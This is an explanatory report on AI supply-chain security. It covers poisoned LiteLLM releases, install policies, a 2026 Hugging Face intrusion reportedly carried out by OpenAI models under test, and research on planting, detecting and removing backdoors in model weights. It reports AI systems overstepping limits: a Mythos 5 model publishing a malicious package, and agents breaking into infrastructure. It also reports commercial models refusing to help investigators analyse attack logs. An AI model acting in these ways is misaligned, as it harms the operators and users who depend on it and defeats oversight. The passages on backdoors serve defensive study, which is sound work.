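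A list of LiteLLM's components would not have included Trivy, because Trivy only ran while LiteLLM's developers were building their package and none of its code was in the result. The faulty FFmpeg decoder in vLLM's video support, by contrast, was part of what operators installed, so a thorough enough list could include it. To see the risk from Trivy, a user would have needed an inventory of the tools in LiteLLM's build pipeline and the permissions of each, which few projects publish.

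### Installing at once or waiting

In March, Dholakia and Jaffer told LiteLLM users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until a verified release came out. Operators who did not update afterward remained exposed to flaws that LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. One was in how the gateway checked API keys. Version 1.83.7 also fixed the MCP test endpoints that attackers were exploiting by June.

But a team that installs every release immediately also installs the poisoned ones. PyPI therefore recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age, such as three days, by which time somebody will probably have found any malware.

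A simple example shows what each policy costs. Suppose that 1,000 companies each rebuild their software once a day, at different times, and always take the newest LiteLLM. A poisoned release stays up for 2.5 hours:

1,000 × 2.5/24 ≈ 104 companies install it

With a three-day wait, none of them does. Now suppose that the developers release an urgent security fix, and that attackers break into 1% of the unpatched companies each day from then on. A daily rebuild leaves a company exposed for half a day on average, and the wait adds three days:

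1,000 × 0.5 × 1% = 5 break-ins without the wait

1,000 × 3.5 × 1% = 35 break-ins with the wait

The wait prevents 104 infections for each poisoned release and causes 30 break-ins for each urgent fix. If an infection and a break-in do equal harm, waiting reduces total harm as long as there are no more than three urgent fixes per poisoned release. For companies that rebuild every hour, the limit rises to about 33, because nearly all 1,000 would have installed the malware without the wait. The assumed break-in rate of 1% a day is pessimistic, since attackers never exploit most flaws and usually take weeks to exploit the rest.

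The wait has to be longer than a poisoned release stays undetected, and in recent cases that time was short. Three days after poisoning LiteLLM, TeamPCP poisoned the Python package of Telnyx, a telephone service, and PyPI quarantined it after 3 hours and 42 minutes. When attackers poisoned LiteLLM again on 21 October, PyPI removed the release after 1 hour and 44 minutes. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies had spotted that release within six minutes. These companies scan new packages as they appear, so waiting would still work even if every ordinary user did it.

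Older cases are less straightforward. Over Christmas 2022, an attacker put a package on PyPI under the same name as a component of PyTorch's nightly test builds, which PyTorch's developers hosted elsewhere. Python's installer gave priority to the PyPI copy, which stayed available for up to five days, longer than the wait in the example. In December 2024, Ultralytics' developers removed two poisoned versions and released a clean one, 8.3.43. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* says users then reported malware in 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, so teams that quickly upgraded from the clean version to one of these were worse off. The publisher can also be an AI model. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had released a malicious PyPI package that ran on 15 systems during misconfigured security tests.

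These cases include only malware that was found, so the detection delay for undiscovered malware is unknown. Attackers could also adapt by making their code lie dormant for a week. A cooldown works best against the rapid credential theft that TeamPCP specialised in.

The sensible policy is to wait before installing new releases, with an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already skip the waiting period for security fixes. But an attacker who controls a maintainer's account could announce a poisoned release as an urgent fix, so a person should at least confirm that the reported flaw exists before installing it.

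LiteLLM has since introduced a different exception for the most severe flaws. It will first give organisations the fix through a private registry and publish it later, because AI agents can quickly turn a public patch into an attack. This gives those organisations time to test the update, but everyone else remains vulnerable in the meantime without knowing that a fix exists.

### Locked versions

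A lock file records the exact version of every dependency, along with a hash, a short code computed from the package file's contents. If the file on PyPI has a different hash, the installer will not install it. Users with a lock file from before 24 March were safe, and so were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which fixes its versions in a similar way.

The hash is important because names and version numbers can be reassigned, as happened with the Trivy tags. A list of versions without hashes, such as the output of `pip freeze`, is not a lock file in PyPI's sense. LiteLLM's first repair to its pipeline named a fixed Trivy version, 0.69.3, but the new commands did not compare the download with a known hash.

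Like a pinned model, a lock file can preserve a bad version. A developer who updated one at noon on 24 March would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one. Lock files are therefore best used with cooldowns.

### Publishing credentials and the October attack

Other defences aim to stop attackers from publishing. LiteLLM's PyPI token was valid until someone revoked it. With Trusted Publishers, PyPI instead gives a named pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. This would probably have stopped the March attack in the form it took, and both LiteLLM and Telnyx have adopted it.

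LiteLLM's developers also separated the environments for testing, security scanning and publishing, and began signing their container images. By October, only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Despite these improvements, on 21 October the pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

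The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis. In May, someone accidentally put the master key to one of LiteLLM's experimental services in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used it to enter the service, which contained a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. The attacker used that token to run jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.

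The laptop rule might still have blocked the release, but that same week the team had relaxed it to let any two engineers publish together, so that customers would get bug fixes daily. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The relaxed rule provided no way to detect that the attacker controlled both accounts.

About 49,000 downloads followed, and this time the official container images were also poisoned. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that within about four and a half hours the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud keys to see which AI models they could run. This is direct evidence that stolen credentials were used, which the download counts and the August archive do not provide.

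### What an attestation can prove

A build attestation is a signed statement of which pipeline produced a file and from which source code. PyPI can attach one to each release that comes through a Trusted Publisher. A version uploaded with a stolen token would lack an attestation, which gives users reason to be suspicious if the project's releases normally have them. LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishers only after March, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual to its users when the first attack came.

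In October the signatures were genuine, because the attacker had taken over the pipeline that made them. A program that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted the container image. But the build records listed the source as Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real project, BerriAI/litellm, so a program that compared the source with the expected name would have rejected it. Attestations are useful only if someone decides in advance what they should contain and uses software to enforce it, since few people would notice an extra hyphen.

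Comparing each package with its source code would also have exposed both attacks. The public code for 1.107.0 was clean, and the malware was in three extra files in the installable package. Automatic analysis can miss even these files. GCVE's record includes a report, dated eight days after the attack, in which Amazon's scanner found nothing malicious in 1.107.0.

Signatures on model weights have the same limit as signatures on packages, since they identify the publisher and not what the file will do.

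Operators cannot repair another project's pipeline, but they can limit which credentials a poisoned package can steal. A build machine that only runs tests does not need the key to the production database, and a gateway can use cloud credentials that expire within the hour. After either LiteLLM attack, a company that took these precautions would have had few keys to replace, and most of those would already have expired.

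## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face by uploading a malicious dataset, which the company's servers opened. The intruder spent about two and a half days inside and obtained passwords, internal data and permission to change some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the models people download. According to the security software company Elastic, OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models, which it had been testing, had probably carried out the attack.

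### Why a hub opens strangers' files

Malicious uploads usually damage the computers of people who download them. For example, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in an image-generation library that let a model repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

Hugging Face also opens uploaded files on its own machines. It reads datasets so that visitors can preview some of the rows on a web page before downloading, and it converts files to other formats. Its Spaces run users' apps, and it can run models for people without a GPU. Besides models, the platform holds more than 500,000 datasets and 1 million apps (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*), so it has to do this work automatically.

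A company that runs other people's apps knows their code is untrusted and normally tries to isolate it, but previewing a dataset looks more like reading a document than running code. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs says that dataset pipelines get almost no security scrutiny because teams treat them as "plumbing". That is one consultant's impression, but it fits this break-in.

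### Two ways in

The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. It describes two ways the dataset ran code on a worker, a program that processes uploaded files: through a dataset loader that could run remote code, and through a flaw in how the worker handled a dataset's configuration. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and Elastic's summary of it corrects the earlier account. According to the summary, the loader let the intruder read files on the server, and only the configuration flaw let the dataset run code.

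That path relied on HDF5, a format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can point to another file that holds some of its data, and a program that opens the dataset will read that data from there. This is useful to a laboratory that keeps its measurements separately. Heber (2026), who directs the non-profit that maintains the format, explains that the intruder uploaded valid HDF5 files that pointed to files on Hugging Face's server. The dataset service read those files and returned their contents as if they were part of the dataset. The contents included the worker's source code and the secrets it used to reach other systems.

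The second path used a template, which is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Some template languages also allow small expressions, which the program evaluates. If a program treats a stranger's text as a template, the stranger can write an expression that runs code. The worker treated part of the dataset's configuration as a template. Access to the worker's source code probably made this weakness easier to find.

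The template language was Jinja2, which is also a PyTorch dependency. Neither Jinja2 nor HDF5 malfunctioned, so a scanner that checked their versions against a list of known flaws would have found nothing. The HDF Group's *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* points out that updating the HDF5 library would not have helped. The fault was in a service that had access to valuable secrets and let uploaded files determine what it read.

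Anyscale defended Ray in much the same way, but the HDF Group also accepts some responsibility. It acknowledges that it designed the feature in 1998 for scientists who trusted their files. The HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* asks people who run services like Hugging Face's which protections would help them without breaking valid uses. One idea is a special profile for untrusted files. PyTorch's experience suggests that such a profile would protect few people if they had to turn it on themselves, but turning it on for everyone would stop some laboratories from opening their own data.

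Hugging Face's `datasets` library had a similar flaw, which has no known connection to the break-in. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-66007 Detail*, a dataset's metadata could name a file outside the dataset's folder, and the library would copy that file in when the user saved the dataset or uploaded it to the hub. Someone who republished a stranger's dataset could therefore publish one of their own private files.

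### From one worker to several clusters

The worker ran in a container on a machine that also ran other containers. According to Hugging Face, the intruder gained control of the machine itself, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. The use of these credentials caused more damage than the original flaw. If the worker had only been able to read one dataset and return its rows, the intruder could have done little with it.

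The intruder entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, 11 July, and the company cut off access on Monday, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The often-quoted total of about 17,600 actions covers the whole four-and-a-half-day campaign, including two days before the intruder reached Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a language model that sorts security alerts and connects related ones. The company then wanted AI agents to reconstruct events from the logs, but the commercial models it tried first refused. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.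 They should also download it in advance, since Hugging Face's hub might itself be under attack.

### What the intruder reached

Hugging Face's first post came three days after it cut off the intruder, and the investigation later found more.

| | Hugging Face on 16 July | Later findings |
|---|---|---|
| Customer data | Still under assessment | Five customer datasets, and records of searches on the dataset service |
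| Internal data | A limited set of internal datasets | One internal database, which the intruder read but apparently did not change |
| Credentials | Several | Service credentials and other secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
| Source code | Not mentioned | A small set of repositories, and permission to change code |
| Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | No tampering found |
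| Container images and packages | "Verified clean" | No unauthorised change released |

Some of the company's defences held. Its controls refused 84 operations against the places where it stores credentials and cluster keys.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* states that the five customer datasets held the solutions to two security benchmarks, and concludes that the intruder had not affected customer data. Hugging Face has since weakened the first claim, and now describes only names and files that suggested a connection with the benchmarks. The second claim is hard to accept because the datasets belonged to customers, whatever they contained.

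### What "verified clean" can establish

Hugging Face checked its published software by comparing the hashes of its container images and packages with the expected values, noze reports. A matching hash is strong evidence that nobody replaced a file after the company recorded its hash, but it does not rule out an earlier change in the source code or during the build, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

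The intruder had permission to change some repositories, so Hugging Face also reviewed them for unauthorised commits and changes to its build jobs. It found none. Together, the two checks are fairly convincing, provided that the intruder could not also edit the records they relied on.

Hugging Face made a weaker claim about the models, datasets and Spaces that its users upload, saying it had "found no evidence of tampering" with them. The strength of that claim depends on what the company's logs recorded and how thoroughly it searched them. Checking user uploads as strictly as its own packages would be much harder because Hugging Face did not make the files. It would need an older record of several million repositories, stored where the intruder could not have reached it.

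Users have some of these records. Anyone who downloaded a model before 11 July can compare that copy's hashes with those of a fresh download. If they match, nobody altered the model between the two downloads. Developers can do the same with the original files of models they published. Checking a few hundred of the most popular models this way would test Hugging Face's statement independently of the company and its logs.

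Outsiders will find it harder to check what the intruder took. Hugging Face found no bulk extraction from its database in the logs it examined, but a password is only a few bytes long, so an intruder can steal one without extracting data in bulk. The company replaced the affected credentials and, as a precaution, advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. That advice was sensible even without evidence of theft, because someone with a stolen token could later upload a malicious file that appeared to come from the token's owner.

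Outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face investigate, but the public findings come from the company. No independent findings were public by 16 August, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 26 August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation into how the agents behaved rather than whether Hugging Face's packages were intact.

### What the repairs prevent

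Hugging Face listed five repairs on 16 July. noze reports that the company later also blocked its containers from reaching the cloud's metadata service, an internal address where a program can get the credentials of the machine it runs on.

| Repair | Type | Effect on a future attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close the two dataset paths | Removal | A dataset can no longer get in by these routes |
| Tighten the rules for what may start on a cluster | Restriction | An intruder has more trouble starting containers with special powers |
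| Block containers from the metadata service | Restriction | A compromised worker cannot get the machine's credentials there |
| Send serious alerts to a responder within minutes, on any day | Monitoring | An intruder has less time, but nothing keeps one out |
| Rebuild machines and replace credentials | Clean-up | None, although this ends the existing intrusion |

Hugging Face has not explained whether it dropped the features behind the two paths or only limited them. The difference matters for HDF5 because the format has several other ways for a file to refer to something outside itself, including external links, virtual datasets and plugins that a program loads as it reads. The HDF Group recommends one policy for all of them. A service that blocked only the feature used in July could still be attacked through the others.

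The list also doesn't include removing secrets from the worker, which would limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. The HDF Group recommends keeping programs that process files away from credentials and sensitive source code. Rapid7, another security company, advises against giving such a worker broad access to cloud credentials or cluster tokens, so that an attacker who takes over one worker doesn't gain access to all the systems around it.

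A preview service needs enough access to fetch the dataset and save the result. Its developers can divide the work between two programs. The first fetches the files and saves the rows but never interprets the files. That is left to the second program, which has no passwords or network connection and can read only the dataset it is processing. If a malicious file takes over the second program, the intruder gets access only to data they uploaded. This design gives the developers a more complex system to maintain, and some datasets will no longer open because they depend on files stored elsewhere.

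Faster alerts would still have helped in July. Hugging Face's promise to alert someone "any day of the week" suggests that its alerts had been slower over the weekend. But an automated attacker can do a lot in a few minutes, so monitoring works best when there are also barriers to slow the intruder down.

### Earlier failures on shared AI hosts

In April 2024, more than two years before the break-in, the cloud security company Wiz described how its researchers uploaded a malicious pickle model and had Hugging Face's servers run it. They could then take on the host machine's identity and reach a cluster that served other customers. They also found that a Space could overwrite container images in a registry that customers shared.

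In May 2024, Wiz reported a similar problem at Replicate, a company that runs models for its customers. Replicate lets customers supply a model inside their own container. Wiz's researchers used such a container to reach a shared queue of requests, where they could have read other customers' prompts and changed the answers. Both companies fixed the flaws before Wiz published them.

Sharing GPUs creates another risk. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, and a container that uses a GPU also needs software, such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, to connect it to the chip. In September 2024, Wiz disclosed a flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, that let a malicious container image access files across the whole machine, including those of other customers. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed in February 2025. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed another flaw that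 allowed an escape from the container, CVE-2025-23266. The risk was greatest for hosts with many customers, because a customer can choose the image, and much lower for companies that run only their own images on their own machines.

The 2026 break-in followed much the same route that Wiz had taken through Hugging Face in 2024, from an uploaded file to a worker, then to the machine running it, and then to the cluster. Wiz had recommended at the time that containers be blocked from obtaining the machine's credentials from the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked this across the affected cluster only after the July break-in. The company may have followed the advice for the service that runs models, which Wiz had tested, but not for the one that reads datasets.

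Wiz's researchers stopped once they had shown that their attack worked, and reported it privately. The 2026 intruder continued, tried many more ways in than a small team could, and took real credentials. The two attacks also used different file formats. Switching models from pickle to safetensors closes the route that Wiz used, but it doesn't prevent an attack through an HDF5 dataset.

Hosts can separate customers more firmly by giving each job its own virtual machine, with its own kernel. An intruder must then break out of the virtual machine as well as the container. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start than containers, which is expensive for a free service that previews hundreds of thousands of datasets. Separate virtual machines would not have been enough in July if the worker inside had still held the same secrets.

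### Working without the hub

A hub can fail in two ways, by going offline or by delivering files that users can no longer trust.

If it goes offline, a server that has already loaded its model keeps working. Problems begin when the operator needs another server, or restarts one that downloads its weights each time. The remedy is to keep a copy, and for most companies this is not expensive. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up

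70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB

so ten of them fit on a single large disk. The copy has to include the tokenizer and configuration files as well as the weights.

An untrustworthy hub is harder to deal with, because everything still appears to work. Pinning a revision is not enough, because someone who controls the hub could deliver altered files under the old revision. Users can detect this only if they keep their own record of each file's hash outside the hub and check every download against it.

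Other hubs and mirrors help mainly with outages. Alibaba's ModelScope carries many of the same models, and some companies run a private mirror that saves a copy of whatever their engineers download. But a mirror that updates automatically will also copy a poisoned file, and may keep it after the original hub has removed it. The mirror's operator could also alter the files. A mirror is safe to use in an emergency if the user can check its files against hashes recorded beforehand.

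A company that relied only on its own copies after July would have missed new models and versions. It makes more sense to keep downloading from Hugging Face while being able to run for a few months without it.

### NVIDIA's planned purchase

On 3 September 2026, less than two months after the break-in, Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, announced that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. NVIDIA already makes the chips that run most large models, along with their drivers, the base images of many containers and the toolkit that connects those containers to the GPU. It is also the largest contributor of models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models. If the purchase goes through, one company will supply several layers of many AI systems and run the hub where users find the other components.

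This could improve security. Huang promised to use NVIDIA's engineers and infrastructure to make the platform safer and more reliable, and properly isolating every worker takes money. But NVIDIA would also decide how prominently Hugging Face labels flaws in NVIDIA's own models, and how quickly it removes them. The same people could write a security notice and decide whether users see it. A mistake in NVIDIA's systems could also affect both the hub and the software users would need to work without it.

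Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, cloud and type of chip, and that nobody would have to use NVIDIA's hardware. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports, citing two unnamed people, that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let NVIDIA capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers.

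The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face was still independent in November 2026. Huang had resigned by then. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has pledged to keep supporting open-source AI, and that Colette Kress is NVIDIA's interim chief executive. Her successor could keep Huang's promises or change the terms on which people use the hub. Either way, companies could keep using weights they had already downloaded under a licence that allows continued use.

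## Backdoors in model weights, and why they cannot be patched like code

A company can download a model from its real developer, in safetensors format, with every hash correct, and still receive a sabotaged model. A backdoor in model weights is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The file contains no malicious instructions for a scanner to find, because the behaviour comes from the same weights that produce the model's normal outputs. This also makes a backdoor hard to remove, and confirming its removal is even harder.

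### How a backdoor gets into the numbers

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. After each batch of text, the training program measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. If a few documents pair a trigger with a strange response, the batches that contain them shift the weights towards that response. The rest of the text does little to reverse this, because the trigger almost never appears in it. After training, each weight is the sum of adjustments from the whole run, and an engineer can't separate out the ones that came from the poisoned documents.

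Attackers can poison the web text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training, or the smaller datasets used later for fine-tuning. Someone who has the finished weights can also alter them and publish the result. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, did this to Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, by changing about 0.0002% of its numbers:

2.78 billion × 0.000002 ≈ 5,600 numbers

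On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are far too few to prove that its normal behaviour was intact, but a buyer's quick trial would probably not have revealed a difference. An engineer with a trusted copy of the original could find the changed weights by comparing the two files, and could then use the original instead. If the developer's own release is poisoned, there may be no clean copy to compare it with.

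Training data is a poor substitute for source code for finding backdoors. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to plant a backdoor alone but reliably planted one when the researchers added clean examples of the same task. The clean examples made it clearer which feature of the poisoned ones went with the bad behaviour. A reviewer who judges each document separately can therefore underestimate what the whole set will teach a model.

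### The 250-document experiment

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of writing. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published a test of this assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times.

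The experiment used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The effect was measured by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

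The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was a shrinking share of the text as the models grew:

| Model size | Training text | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the poisoning less effective. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

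The figure of 250 documents has become better known than the conditions behind it. The backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is easy to teach. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The pretraining experiments tested models before the further training that turns them into assistants, so they don't show whether the backdoor would have reached a finished product. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them in from outside.

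### What follow-up experiments found in 2026

That last step is harder than it looks, though far from impossible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text posted in a website's comments would end up in a training set. They simulated the postings instead of making them. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had comments, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters that developers use to select good text:

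0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which is feasible with automated posting. However, some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed the signal from gibberish-type poison, so the attack in the 250-document experiment would probably fail against such a developer. But about two-thirds of planted false claims survived the rewriting.

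Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. Ordinary fine-tuning removed more of this bias from larger models than from smaller ones. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command, so single-attempt success rates are lower.

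| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kind of file path that can occur naturally on the victim's machine | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string that the attacker has to place in the agent's input | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

So a backdoor from pretraining can survive the full training of an agent, which the 2025 experiment had left open. The same study also shows that the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to other behaviours. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts that contained the rare string, in a single training run. That was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed, but they were much shorter, so the total of about 500,000 tokens was close to the 420,000 in the earlier experiment.

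The two 2026 studies disagree about whether size makes a model more vulnerable after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. The disagreement may also reflect differences in method, since one study taught models a fixed command, the other taught them a mild preference between companies, and the fine-tuning differed too. Neither group trained a model larger than 4 billion parameters, so the trend for the largest commercial models is still a guess.

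### Searching for an unknown trigger

Standard tests do not reveal backdoors. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks and ordinary command-line tasks. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since even three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 125 trillion combinations. Researchers have therefore looked for traces that a backdoor leaves in the model.

One way to look for a backdoor is to let the model generate text freely and check whether it repeats poisoned text it has memorised. Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner Bullwinkel and colleagues built in 2026, uses this approach. It can work only if the model has memorised its trigger and happens to generate it.

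*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 sampled texts related to this topic. A topic can be phrased in many ways, so the model had no fixed phrase to repeat.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead ranked every token in the vocabulary using only a fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, planted in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar then trained eight models to evade the method, as an attacker who had read the paper could also do. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, but the rule for combining the parts no longer picked it out.

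Tanveer tested a scanner that combines several such signs on 22 model files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious". The scanner can help an investigator who already has a reason to look at a particular file, but a company that rejected every file with a warning would have rejected all 22. The same files were used to develop the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

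Inspecting a model's internal activity while it runs has shown more clearly how triggers work. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break the model's activity down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch, which the researchers could suppress by removing certain other features. However, they knew the trigger from the start, and an operator inspecting a suspicious download usually doesn't know it.

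### Training a backdoor out

Training a model further on clean data, the obvious remedy for a suspected backdoor, may not remove it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that they survived safety training. Souly and colleagues add that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

Newer results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch language. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they compared only three cases, too few to explain why. Hu and colleagues put their agents through three stages of clean training, and the most effective backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate had been low before the first stage because the model had not yet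 learned the conversation format in which the backdoor appeared, so the clean training that made the agent useful to its developer also made the backdoor effective.

Published success rates for removal methods may also overstate how well they work on downloaded models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly tested defences on models with at most 5% of their training data poisoned. That limit is realistic when an outsider plants the poison, but a malicious publisher who trains the model can poison as much of the data as they like.

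An operator who knows the trigger could try to block it at the gateway. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that two backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters still misbehaved when the trigger words and their position in the prompt were changed. By contrast, phrases that merely resembled the trigger usually did not activate Souly and colleagues' backdoors. A filter for one phrase could therefore stop one backdoor but miss another, and the operator would have to test many variants of the trigger to learn which kind they have.

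The same uncertainty remains after any repair. A model that no longer responds to the known trigger could still respond to a second one or to a reworded version of the first.

### What can take the place of a patch

No available response to a backdoor in model weights has all the advantages of the fix FFmpeg's developers made to their video decoder. They added 11 lines of code, which anyone can read. Anyone can also run the decoder on a malformed file and see that it now rejects it. The other parts of FFmpeg work as before.

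| Response | Effect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on cleaned data | Produces new weights | The developer has to find the poison, pay for the training again and retest everything, because all the model's behaviour may change |
| Fine-tune the existing weights | May weaken the backdoor | The backdoor may survive, and nobody can test for triggers they don't know |
| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the bad weights at once | The earlier version has to be clean, which is unlikely if the poison was in the pretraining data |
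| Filter outputs or restrict actions | Limits the harm | The backdoor stays, and the filter has to recognise what it does |
| Withdraw the model | Stops new downloads | Existing copies keep working |

Retraining a 13-billion-parameter model from Souly and colleagues' experiment would mean processing 260 billion tokens again to remove the effect of 420,000 poisoned ones. A developer with a commercial model would probably try fine-tuning first, and would then have to release the model without being sure that the backdoor was gone.

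Restricting actions is the most dependable defense for agents, because an agent with a backdoor has to run a command to do damage, whatever the trigger was. Hu and colleagues recommend isolating the agent, giving it only the permissions it needs, and asking a person to confirm risky operations. These restrictions work even if nobody has detected the backdoor, but they help much less with a chat service, where the harm lies in the answer. A filter can catch gibberish, but it would have trouble detecting that a model had begun to recommend one manufacturer slightly too often.

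### Copies that a correction does not reach

Even if a developer manages to produce a clean version of a poisoned model, replacing the original file doesn't change the models other people have already made from it.

A merged model shows the problem most plainly. Developers often combine two models that descend from the same base by averaging their weights:

merged = ½A + ½B

If A's developer releases a corrected version, A′, the merged file is still ½A + ½B. Its owner can calculate ½A′ + ½B if they still have B and remember the proportions. If A′ was trained from scratch, this will probably fail, because weights in the same positions in A′ and B no longer serve the same functions and their average is likely to be useless.

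The owner of a fine-tuned copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on A′, which requires the original data and settings. Quantized copies, which store each number less precisely to save memory, are the easiest to replace because the conversion is mostly mechanical, but someone still has to do it. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people often call a quantized copy by the same name as the original. A user who hears that the model has been corrected may therefore think their copy has been too.

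The backdoor may not have survived in every copy. Rounding could wipe out a very small change to the weights, and averaging with another model could weaken it. Tanveer warns that people must test whether a backdoor persists through fine-tuning, merging and conversion, rather than assume it does or doesn't. Warning everyone who uses a derived model would therefore cause some false alarms, but if the warning covered only the original, people using dangerous copies would not be alerted.

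Bundled libraries create a similar problem in ordinary software, but OpenCV's developers could have replaced their old copy of FFmpeg by simply rebuilding OpenCV with a newer one. The owner of a fine-tuned model has to retrain it and then check that it still does its job.

### Whether a flawed model can get a CVE

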